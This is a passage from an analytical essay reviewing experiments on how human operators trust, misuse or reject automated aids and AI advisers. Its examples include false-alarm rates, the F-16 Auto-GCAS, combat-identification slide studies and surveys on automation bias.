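share of alarms that are right = (hit rate × threat rate) / (hit rate × threat rate + false-alarm rate × harmless rate)

The hit rate is the share of threats that the aid catches. Harmless cases outnumber threats by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless cases can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

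The operator sees this aid at its worst because he investigates its alarms, and nearly three quarters of them are false. When the aid gives no alarm, it is right more than 99.8% of the time, but he has little occasion to notice because nothing happens. The aid would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.9% for half of its alarms to be right, and to about 0.2% for nine in ten to be right.

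This difficulty is easy to miss in experiments. About half of the Fort Sill slides contained a soldier, and at that rate 95% of the same aid's alarms would be correct. The Army's drone operators also worked with alerts that were right 70% or 90% of the time. On a real watch, where threats are rare, a much larger share of the alarms from an equally good aid could be false.

### Crying wolf

Jackson and colleagues found that people were less willing to act on alarms from an aid prone to false alarms than from one prone to misses. This is an example of the cry wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after too many false ones. Trust had fallen about as far in both groups, so a general loss of trust cannot fully explain the difference.

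Ignoring an alarm is sometimes the right choice. In the example with 2% threats, an alarm raises the chance of a threat from 2% to 28%. An operator who ignores every alarm lets 190 extra threats through, while answering them all takes 680 responses. If every response is equally burdensome, answering is worthwhile whenever the harm from an ignored threat is more than about 3.6 times the burden of one response. Glancing at a second screen is easily worthwhile, but sending a patrol or breaking off an attack might not be if the threat is minor.

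The experiment by Zuniga and colleagues shows what people do when responding requires almost nothing of them. Sixty undergraduates used a mouse to keep a drill on a moving box in a simulated mine, earning three minerals a second. In a second window, hidden from view, a cart occasionally turned red. Switching windows and pressing a key earned participants 100 minerals if the cart was red and lost them 50 if it was blue. An automated aid sounded a tone when it classified the cart as red.

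Each participant worked with one of four aids, and the researchers built all four to be equally good at telling a ready cart from an unready one. They measured this ability with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 85% becomes about 1.04. An aid that sounds its tone more readily catches more of the ready carts but also gives more false alarms, and d′ can stay the same. The aid least prone to alarm caught 67% of the ready carts and gave false alarms on 3% of the others. The most prone caught 91% and gave false alarms on 15%. All four aids had a d′ of about 2.3.

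Participants answered about 97% of tones on average, with no significant difference between the groups, whereas those with the alarm-prone aids should have ignored more tones if false alarms had put them off. Participants checked the cart unprompted about equally often whichever aid they had, and the number of prompted checks rose with the number of tones. Zuniga and colleagues conclude that participants were following the alarm rate and were largely indifferent to how the aid behaved otherwise.

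That conclusion needs some care. The rise in prompted checks adds little to the 97% figure, because people who answer nearly every tone will check more often when there are more tones. The behaviour also doesn't show that participants failed to notice the aid's errors. In every group the tone was right more often than not, so answering it gained more than 50 minerals on average, before subtracting the three minerals lost for each second spent looking away from the drill. Answering every tone was therefore the right policy as long as a look took less than about 17 seconds, even for someone who had counted every false alarm. The experiment didn't collect trust ratings or tell participants when the aid had missed a cart, so it can't show what they thought of the aid.

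Zuniga and colleagues suspect they got this result because checking had no real downside, and they planned to make each check more burdensome. They also wrote a computer model of the task that learned only from rewards and kept no memory of the aid's earlier errors. The model closely reproduced the number of prompted checks, although matching four group averages is not a hard test. The cry wolf effect probably depends on how burdensome an alarm is to answer as well as on how often it is false.

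### When the errors come, and how far the damage spreads

People's trust in an automated aid depends partly on when its errors occur, though the order would not matter to an operator who kept a perfect tally and believed that the aid's reliability never changed. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, had younger and older adults operate a simulated agricultural vehicle. They did a tracking task by hand while an imperfect automated system warned them of collisions. The system's errors came in the first half of the session, in the second half, or throughout. Participants trusted the system less and judged it less reliable when its errors were more recent.

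Giving more weight to recent errors can be reasonable, because real systems can break or move into conditions that do not suit them. If an aid makes 20 errors in 200 slides and all of them fall within the last 40, it has been right only half the time over that stretch. An operator who is right on 75% of slides should stop using it until he knows what has happened, since random errors would almost never cluster this way. But a single error on the last slide of a session is no stronger evidence against the aid than the same error on the first, and a trust questionnaire given straight afterwards may exaggerate the harm to trust.

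Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and found that failures affected trust more than correct recommendations did. This difference is reasonable when people expect the aid to be right most of the time.

People can lose trust even in equipment that has made no errors. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, asked participants to monitor two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, although it was perfectly reliable. If both drones run the same software, a failure in one is evidence about the other, but a long enough run of successes by the reliable drone should outweigh that evidence.

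Fighter pilots may be better at judging each machine separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024), a press report, describes a study by the US Air Force and two contractors that found no evidence that one drone's failures affected pilots' trust in the others. The difference could come from the pilots' experience or from the task, and telling which would require testing both groups on the same task.

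### Nuisance activations in the F-16

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) has to deal with most of these problems at once. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with stored terrain data. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and hands control back. It protects pilots who have blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of where the ground is. Pilots can switch it off, so its benefit depends on whether they accept it.

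An unwanted activation, which pilots call a nuisance fly-up, resembles an error on an easy case. A pilot on a strafing run points the aircraft at the ground on purpose and knows when he means to pull out, but the system has information only about the flight path. A fly-up that looks like an obvious mistake to him may therefore be based on a correct prediction of what would happen if he did nothing.

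The developers treated this as a question of timing. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flight tests in which pilots flew toward terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The results gave the latest point at which a pilot would still find an automatic recovery premature. The "nuisance budget" is the short interval between that point and the last moment at which a full-strength recovery would just clear the ground. A recovery must start within this interval to clear the ground without annoying the pilot.

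Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what had shaped their trust in a crash-avoidance system. The most important factor was the system's ability to avoid false alarms, followed by its reliability in preventing crashes. Next came display symbols that showed when it was about to act and a recovery manoeuvre that resembled the pilots' own. These findings rest on the pilots' explanations of their trust rather than on how often they left the system on, and test pilots know such a system far better than most of its users do. Still, false alarms were as important to these serving professionals, who worked with real aircraft, as they are in the laboratory research.

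Earlier opposition to Auto-GCAS is harder to interpret. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an aviation safety society, mentions "fierce resistance" from pilots during development, which began in 1983 or earlier. Pilots may have remembered the nuisance alarms of older warning systems, but many must have objected before seeing Auto-GCAS make an error. Lyons and colleagues attribute the concern over acceptance to the system taking control away from the pilot, which is a reason to reject even a system that made no errors.

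After the system entered service in late 2014, complaints centred on strafing. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016), an article by a former F-16 pilot, quotes a test squadron member who counted three nuisance fly-ups in 1,000 hours of the squadron's flying. He added that pilots who kept to the prescribed speed and angle on a strafing run did not trigger the system. Every current or former F-16 pilot Jaros interviewed liked the system. This evidence is anecdotal, however. Jaros had lost colleagues in the kind of crash the system is designed to prevent, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less willing to talk to him.

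Three nuisance fly-ups in 1,000 hours is a low rate, but real emergencies are rarer still. If a pilot needed rescue once in 100,000 hours, there would be 300 nuisance fly-ups for every rescue, and fewer than 1% of activations would save anyone. By that measure the system would look far worse than the aid whose alarms were right 28% of the time. But a pilot who flies 200 hours a year would have a nuisance fly-up less than once a year, and another pilot told Jaros that he could easily override one. The system could also save the pilot's life. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's own page, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved.

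The system's developers ranked doing no harm first, avoiding interference second, and avoiding collisions third. Where the last two conflict, this ranking means accepting some misses to prevent false alarms. A pilot who finds the system a nuisance can switch it off, and it then can't prevent any collisions.

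## Preferring one's own judgement, or a colleague's, to a better aid

An operator who rejects an aid usually relies on his own judgement or a colleague's instead. He can reject a good aid without thinking badly of it if he trusts that judgement more.

### Trust in the aid and confidence in oneself

In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, people's use of the automation depended on how capable they thought it was compared with themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues built their account of reliance on this comparison. They call its outcome the perceived utility of the aid, which amounts to a difference:

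perceived utility = perceived reliability of the aid − perceived reliability of the operator

On this account, people rely on the aid when they think it is more accurate than they are. Suppose again that the aid is right on 90% of slides and the operator on 75%. If a few errors lead him to estimate the aid's accuracy at 82%, he will still use it if he judges his own accuracy correctly. If he overrates himself at 85% but judges the aid correctly, he will use it too. He rejects it only if he makes both mistakes. A few visible errors may therefore be enough to make an operator reject the aid if he is also overconfident.

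Dzindolet and colleagues expected operators to overrate themselves. They cite research in which people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, were overconfident in negotiations, and exaggerated their part in a group's work. That research is general social psychology, so it makes overconfidence among operators plausible but does not establish it.

People may also judge their own errors leniently because they know what caused them. A student who misses a soldier may remember that he blinked or was looking at the wrong corner, and dismiss the miss as a lapse. He doesn't know why the detector erred unless someone tells him, and students in the Fort Sill research were more forgiving of the detector when someone explained its errors.

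Without feedback, an operator cannot see his own errors, only his disagreements with the aid. If their errors are independent, the operator and aid in the example will disagree on about 60 of 200 slides, with the aid right on 45 of those and the operator on 15. If he assumes he was right every time, he will conclude that the aid made 60 errors when it made 20, and put its reliability at 70%.

### Choosing whose answers earn the reward

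Students in the Fort Sill choice experiments were in a similar position until the end of the session, when the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. The researchers then asked whose answers should earn the cafeteria coupons.

The totals should have corrected any false impression left by the disagreements. Yet 81% of the students who learned that the detector had done far better than they had chose to be paid for their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, 67% of students ignored an aid that made half as many errors as they did. Both figures describe what college students did when they knew that the aid had erred. In the first experiment, the students had also committed to an answer before seeing the detector's, which may itself encourage disuse.

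Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to justify their choice in writing. In one experiment, only 23% said they trusted themselves more than the detector, though others may have been unwilling or unable to give this reason.

Among students who had learned that they and the detector had made about the same number of errors, 71% wrote that relying on the detector would not earn them more. They were right, so their choice was not disuse. But the same reasoning would have justified choosing the detector, so it does not explain why they preferred themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on oneself gives an illusion of control.

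Others felt they ought to earn their own reward. One student wrote that being paid for his or her own performance seemed more "fair". Some students in this experiment had a human aid, an earlier participant's answers, instead of the detector. About 44% of them gave a moral reason of this kind, compared with 17% of those with the detector. Students were evidently more uncomfortable profiting from another student's work than from a machine's, so this motive for rejecting an aid has little to do with disliking algorithms.

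Such reasons are easier to understand given how little money was involved. A student who was right on 75% of slides could expect $3.75 from the ten reward slides. A perfect aid would have earned $5.00, and one with half as many errors as the student about $4.38, so refusing the latter cost about 60 cents. Some students may have been willing to give that up to earn the reward themselves. On a real watch, much of the harm from refusing good advice falls on other people. The experiments show that many people will reject a more accurate aid when little depends on it, but the 67% and 81% are poor predictions of how often operators would do so on duty.

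Dzindolet and colleagues suspected that disuse would be worse in combat. This conflicts with their prediction that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their experiments.

### Refusing an aid known to be better

A student who chooses his own answers after seeing the totals may not believe them, or may believe them and still prefer his own answers. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, treat these as different mistakes. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how good the automated or manual option is. In an action error, he knowingly chooses the option with the lower expected outcome. They also describe recognition errors, in which the operator does not realise he has a choice.

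Appraisal errors and action errors call for different remedies. Accurate feedback can correct an appraisal error, but an operator who is making an action error already believes what the feedback would show. An operator's choice alone does not show which error he made, so a researcher has to ask him which option he thinks is more accurate and then see whether he chooses it.

The students' written reasons partly indicate which kind of error they made. Those who trusted the detector less than themselves probably made appraisal errors, if the detector was in fact better. Those who wanted to earn their own reward may have known that the detector would earn more. Beck and colleagues would count their choice as an action error, because they expected fewer coupons from it. It is less clear that the choice was irrational, since the students may have cared about more than coupons.

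In a thesis supervised by Beck, *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, Cornelius (2015) studied action errors under their newer name, "intent errors". Participants made simulated firing decisions, some with advice from a machine that was never wrong. A correct decision earned zero, three or six credit points, depending on the group.

Participants with the machine made fewer errors than those without it. They were faster when they answered correctly but slower when they answered incorrectly. The machine's advice was always correct, so every wrong answer in the aided group went against it. The delay may mean that people weighed the advice before rejecting it, or that they were unsure whether to believe it, and the response times do not show which. The number of points had no significant effect. This result does not support the prediction that larger rewards reduce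 disuse, although a few credit points are a weak substitute for the consequences of a real decision to fire.

### Ignoring flawless advice

The Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) describes an experiment by the laboratory's scientists and researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara. People played an online game modelled on the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray the others. An AI offered advice in every round, but players had to open it themselves and could ignore it. One version always recommended the best move. Others were designed to make mistakes, required the player to enter information by hand, or gave reasons for their suggestions.

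Players disagreed with the AI in two thirds of their decisions, regardless of how many errors it made. If visible errors had been the main cause, players should have followed the error-free version more often. Rejection can therefore be common even when the AI makes no errors.

The figure is a less clear measure of how often people reject advice they have read. Players had to open the advice, so some disagreements may have come from players who never saw it, which would be closer to a recognition error than to a considered refusal. The figure also counts decisions rather than people, so it does not directly support the headline's claim about "most people". Some players may also have cooperated on principle when the AI recommended betrayal to gain points.

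The results on self-rated skill fit the idea that people compare the aid with themselves. Before playing, people rated their familiarity with the game. Those who claimed more familiarity used the AI less, whatever its accuracy, and performed significantly worse than those who claimed less. They apparently used it less because they did not know that they needed help.

When the AI justified its suggestions, players who claimed high familiarity did not agree with it more often, and they became less aware of what was happening in the game. James Schaffer, a scientist at the laboratory, interpreted the lower awareness as a symptom of over-trust, but that is hard to reconcile with the players' continued refusal to follow the advice. The explanations may instead have distracted the players from the game.

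In a questionnaire after the game, the least competent players were the most likely to say they trusted the AI, although they had neglected its advice. The players were members of the public, not soldiers, so the study supports a general point about self-confidence but does not show how common the problem is in military units.

### What aviators hand over to automation

The choice is different for an operator with several jobs to do at once, because doing one by hand takes attention from the others. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Seventeen active-duty Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, each completed four simulated trials of about five minutes. In every trial they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor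 systems and handle communications at the same time.

The aviators could switch on automation for any of these tasks at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Ranes and colleagues measured the aviators' general trust in automation beforehand, their trust in this system after each trial, and how long they left the automation on.

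Aviators who were more inclined to trust automation in general also reported more trust in this system, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. They used it about equally at both levels of reliability. Their task scores improved by about one point for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was on.

How often the aviators used the automation depended heavily on the task. Over four trials each, the 17 aviators had 68 chances to hand over each task. On their own initiative, they handed over resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so handing them over frees the operator for other work. An aviator might reasonably hand over tracking even if he thinks he could do it better himself.

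The lack of a link between trust and use is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the study had only 17 participants. A sample that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between general trust and use only if the correlation is about 0.63 or higher, which would be strong. The trials also provide little evidence about reactions to a visible error, because the researchers lowered reliability by adjusting how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets. An aviator with three other tasks to watch might not have noticed the difference in five minutes.

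The study's result on control also has more than one possible explanation. Automation stayed on for more of the trial when the aviators had switched it on themselves than when they had accepted it after a prompt. Ranes and colleagues conclude that operators rely on automation more when the decision is theirs. But an aviator could switch it on at the start, while a prompt came only after his performance had dropped, when less of the trial remained. To separate control from timing, the researchers would have to prompt some aviators at the same point in the trial at which others switched it on unprompted.

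### A human adviser or an automated one

Operators often have advice from a colleague as well as a machine. The Fort Sill students predicted that an earlier participant would make about 46 errors and the detector 14, but that participant was only another student. A trained specialist is a stronger alternative to a machine, and several experiments have let people with military experience choose between human and automated advice.

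In one series, participants had to pick the safest route for a military convoy when a human adviser and an automated tool recommended different ones. *Differences in trust between human and automated decision aids* (2016) reports that, among the 126 participants in one version, those who felt a heavier workload trusted the automated tool less, and those who saw more risk trusted the human adviser more. The aviators, by contrast, accepted more prompts to use automation when they felt busier. This may be because automation in the flight simulation took over a job, while a convoy planner still had to settle a disagreement between two advisers. The convoy result also concerns trust, whereas the aviators' result concerns behaviour.

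*Leading the Convoy* compares 126 undergraduates with 29 special operations personnel who were taking a course at a US Army base. Participants could follow the tool, follow the human, or take a route that neither had recommended. The military group chose the unrecommended route more often than the students did, a difference that was narrowly significant (p = 0.011, against a threshold of 0.0125). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the tool or in how often they followed the human.

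Experience may have made the special operations personnel more willing to trust their own reading of the map. They also saw less risk in the situation and felt a lighter workload. Among the students, a lighter workload went with more trust in the tool, so workload does not readily explain why the military group relied on their own judgement. But the two groups differed in much besides military experience, including almost 20 years in average age. Choosing the unrecommended route also counts as disuse only if one of the recommended routes was better. The comparison does show that a sample of students can give a misleading picture of how often trained personnel will ignore both advisers.

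Other convoy results conflict. Lyons and Stokes ran the original experiment with 40 people from an air base, about 40% of them military. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) reports that those participants chose the automated aid more often as risk increased, while the later experiment with students found no significant difference in how often they chose each adviser. Marchand and colleagues suspected that age and experience explained the conflict, so they expected experienced pilots to favour an AI adviser and student pilots to have no preference.

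They tested this with 37 French student pilots, aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons, aged 29 to 46. The task simulated close air support, which is air attacks on enemy ground targets near friendly troops. A ground controller and an autonomous drone with AI each supplied an aerial image of the supposed target. The images showed different places, and the participant had five seconds to choose one. A label gave each adviser's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Each participant made 64 choices, covering every combination of labels four times.

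| Stated reliability | Students choosing the human's image | Operational aircrew choosing the human's image |
|---|---|---|
| Human more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Both groups usually followed the adviser labelled more reliable, but both leaned toward the human. When the human was labelled more reliable, students chose the AI 24% of the time and operational aircrew 11%. When the AI was labelled more reliable, students chose the human 37% of the time and operational aircrew 28%. Haste could explain some poor choices in either direction, so the gap between the two rates is a better estimate of how strongly each group favoured the human than the second rate alone. The gap was 13 percentage points for students and 17 for operational aircrew.

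Experience made a clear difference only when the human was more reliable than the AI. In that case, operational aircrew chose the human more often than students did. When the two were equally reliable, aircrew also chose the human more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). When the AI was more reliable, aircrew chose the human slightly less often than students did, and this difference was not significant either. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that experienced aircrew reject a better AI more often, but it does contradict the prediction that they would favour the AI.

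Preferring a human to an equally reliable aid is not disuse, because neither choice is better on the stated figures. Aircrew who had flown real missions of this kind may also have known things about ground controllers that a percentage doesn't capture. If they gave the stated figures less weight for that reason, their preference may have been reasonable judgement rather than a bias against machines.

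None of the French participants saw either adviser succeed or fail, so their choices show only their initial preferences. Marchand and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Merritt and others (2015) in which people learned how reliable the advisers were by working with them. These participants at first chose the automated adviser more often, then moved toward the human. Disappointment could explain that shift and part of the forecasting results.

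## How rejection of aids relates to automation bias

Experiments on automation bias suggest that the same operator can be prone both to rejecting good advice and to following bad advice. In one experiment, students underrated an aid, yet often followed its advice when their own instruments showed that it was wrong.

### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, describes that experiment and divides automation bias into two kinds of error. Operators make errors of omission when they miss a problem because they relied too much on the aid to flag it. They make errors of commission when they comply too readily with the aid's instructions, either without checking them or despite contradictory information.

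Eighty undergraduates completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the monitor could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

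The table shows how many events participants handled correctly on average. The unaided figure in the third row comes from subtracting the other results from the total.

| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the monitor was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

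Participants with the monitor did better overall, so refusing to use it would have been disuse. But they also mishandled about six events that participants without it handled correctly. Someone who obeyed every instruction and never looked at a gauge would have handled 88 events correctly, and participants with the monitor averaged barely more than that.

Participants obeyed the monitor even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate afterwards was 81%. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Judging by a questionnaire, they would have seemed at risk of disuse, when in fact they misused the monitor.

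Participants who thought the monitor had given more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors, according to Skitka's table (a correlation of −0.44), although her text describes the opposite relationship. Participants who said the monitor let them offload responsibility for the events made more commission errors (0.66). These correlations come from 39 people who answered after the session, so they cannot show whether noticing errors made people more careful or careful people noticed more errors.

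### Conditions that favour over-reliance

People check automation less when they have other work to do. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested people on a flight simulation in which automation did the monitoring and participants had to notice when it failed. When this was their only task, they caught failures efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They over-relied on the automation only when they also had to do two other tasks by hand.

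Over-reliance also depended on how steadily the automation performed. For some participants the automation was right at a constant rate, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and for others it alternated between those rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were much worse at detecting its failures than those with alternating automation. Dzindolet and colleagues note that over-reliance occurred at both constant rates, so people became complacent even when the automation failed nearly half the time.

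People can therefore become complacent without a long run of correct advice, but such a run probably encourages complacency. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Perhaps a noticeable drop in performance reminds people that the automation can fail. If so, the visible errors that lead some operators to reject a good aid may keep others from following it blindly.

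Without feedback, an operator who over-relies on an aid is unlikely to find out. Suppose he accepts all 200 verdicts of an aid that is right 90% of the time, and nobody tells him the correct answers. He notices none of its 20 errors, so the aid seems perfect to him.

An operator who relies too heavily on an aid may be badly surprised when one of its errors has consequences he can't overlook, and may then stop using it altogether. He would have gone from misuse to disuse even though the aid had not changed. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments followed people long enough to see it happen.

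Motivation could also lead the same person to rely too much on an aid at some times and reject it at others. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that fatigue, boredom and extra tasks push people toward an aid, and that severe penalties make them do the work themselves. An operator might then follow an aid uncritically on a dull, busy watch but refuse its help in combat.

### Why reducing one failing need not increase the other

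Researchers have partly blamed over-reliance on automation for the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, and rejection of a correct identification for the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Policy has paid more attention to over-reliance. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, nearly 60 states had by October 2024 endorsed a declaration on military AI that urges them to train personnel to reduce automation bias.

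How such training affects disuse depends on what operators learn. In the earlier example, the operator is right on 75% of slides and the aid on 90%. They disagree on 60 of the 200 slides, and the aid is right on 45 of those. The table compares three ways he might handle the disagreements.

| What the operator does | Correct verdicts rejected | Wrong verdicts followed | Errors on the 60 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
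| Accepts two verdicts in three, at random | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Accepts one verdict in three, at random | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Checks, then accepts 40 correct verdicts and 3 wrong ones | 5 | 3 | 8 |

An operator who accepts two out of three verdicts at random will follow some wrong ones and reject some correct ones. If training only makes him more wary, he follows fewer wrong verdicts but rejects more correct ones, and makes ten more errors overall. If he learns to recognise when the aid is wrong, he makes fewer errors of both kinds. That kind of training is harder to design because he needs information besides the verdict, such as a gauge reading or knowledge of what confuses the detector.

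*What is Human in Judgment?* argues that a person with a strong automation bias must have little algorithm aversion. That is true of someone who is equally ready to accept advice in every situation, but most people probably aren't. They may follow an aid when they are busy and overrule it when they have time to check for themselves.

They may also treat its alarms and silences differently. In the earlier example of rare threats, most of the aid's alarms were false, but there was almost never a threat when it was silent. An operator could learn to ignore the alarms and also stop checking when there were none. He would then miss all 200 threats in 10,000 cases, 190 by rejecting correct alarms and 10 through errors of omission.

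Even the two kinds of automation bias can respond differently to training. In a second experiment, Skitka's team put 144 students through a similar simulation, working alone or in pairs. The team told some students that they could check the monitor's instructions, told others that they had to, and taught the rest about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The students taught about the errors made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.31 among those told they had to check and 3.84 among those told they could.

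None of the training affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85. A likely reason is that the monitor was silent on these events, so no instruction prompted the students to remember their training. Working with a partner didn't reduce either kind of error. Skitka's analysis of the training covered only the events on which the monitor failed, so it does not show whether the students who made fewer commission errors also began to reject correct instructions.

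### Whether the advice comes before or after the operator's answer

The order in which operators see the evidence, give an answer and receive advice may make them more likely to misuse or disuse an aid. Most of the research on this question uses the Fort Sill slides. Dzindolet et al. (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, had 91 college students judge 226 slides, with or without an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The students with the aid (probably about 68, judging by the statistical test) saw its answer before giving their own.

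The students erred with a probability of 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The researchers treated the first number as a measure of misuse and the second as a measure of disuse, and concluded that misuse was more common at every level of reliability.

The numbers do not support so strong a conclusion. If the slides the aid got wrong were not unusually hard, a student who ignored it completely would err equally often whether it was right or wrong. Any attention to the aid makes a student more likely to err when it is wrong and less likely to err when it is right. The gap therefore shows that the students paid attention to the aid, but not that they paid too much.

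Whether they relied on it too much depends on how good it was. If the same two probabilities held at every level of reliability, a student's overall error rate would be:

error rate = (aid's reliability × 0.13) + (aid's error rate × 0.27)

With the 90% aid, this comes to 14.4 errors per 100 slides. A student who always followed that aid would have made 10, so on average these students relied on it too little. With the 60% aid, they would have made 18.6 errors, compared with 40 if they had always followed it. They relied on it too much only if they would have made fewer than 18.6 errors without it. The same habits could therefore lead to disuse of one aid and misuse of another.

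These totals are approximate. The researchers used signal detection theory to calculate the probabilities from students' answers and confidence ratings, so 0.27 and 0.13 are not simple percentages of wrong answers.

In the Fort Sill experiments where students answered before seeing the detector's verdict, the main problem was disuse. Most students chose to be paid for their own answers even after learning that the detector had done far better. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to automation bias, which can influence an answer only if the advice comes first.

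The explanation is plausible because an operator who is still undecided can save effort by adopting the aid's verdict, while one who has already answered must admit a mistake to switch to it. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1994 experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which an aid gave pilots a poor flight plan. Many of those pilots explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had not seen the aid's plan.

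However, the two sets of slide experiments differed in more than the order of events. When the advice came first, the researchers counted errors slide by slide. When it came second, students could not revise their answers, and the researchers measured disuse by a single choice about whose answers would earn a reward. The first group might have shown the same result if given that choice. Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison "indirect evidence", and it is only suggestive.

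A better test would use the same slides and the same aid for everyone. Half would see the aid's verdict before answering, and the other half would answer first, then see the verdict and could change their answer. Counting final errors the same way for both groups would isolate the effect of order.

### Knowledge of AI and the willingness to switch

Two larger surveys let people change their answers after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether knowing more about AI protects people from automation bias and algorithm aversion. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile.

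After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training, and they randomized whether each recommendation was correct.

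Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to over-rely on it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience, then estimated how often people with different scores would switch after advice from the AI. The estimate rose from 20% at the lowest score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest score. They compare this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

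The curve is evidence that background knowledge matters, but switching is a poor measure of algorithm aversion or automation bias because it counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the 20% switching rate among beginners as aversion, yet treat the lower rate of 16% among the most knowledgeable as balance. The top of the curve is also based on relatively few people, since three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to about 0.9.

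A further analysis, limited to people who had done badly in practice, gives better support for the idea of balance. Among switches that either corrected or introduced an error, the proportion that corrected one rose from about 50% for people with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. If people with more background in AI were better at telling good advice from bad, they could avoid some misuse without increasing disuse.

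Switching also varied with skill at the task. Participants who got every practice answer wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every answer right. This fits the view that people compare an aid with themselves. On average, though, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice answers right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Since the advice was correct about half the time, someone who was guessing would have done no worse on average by following it.

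### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers thought the cadets might show more automation bias, because pressure to act quickly might make future officers over-rely on AI, or less, because military training might make them more discerning. In either case, they predicted that the cadets would show less algorithm aversion.

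They measured both failings in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. They reported automation bias (switching to a wrong AI recommendation) in 3.9% of cadets' trials and 9.0% of the public's, and algorithm aversion (rejecting correct AI advice) in 44.4% and 45.1%, respectively. On these figures, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public but rejected good advice about as often.

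The researchers probably calculated the aversion figures from all trials with AI advice, although they write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Their percentages for cadets use 516 trials. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, so about 524 trials (236 × 5 × 4/9) should have included AI advice. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to the 1,592 reported. Random advice about a choice between two answers should contradict the first answer only half the time, so there should have been about 262 disagreements for the cadets and 780 for the public.

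The researchers therefore probably included every easy trial with AI advice, even those where the participant already agreed with it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received correct advice and kept his answer would then count as having rejected the advice. This is an inference from the totals, but two other results support it.

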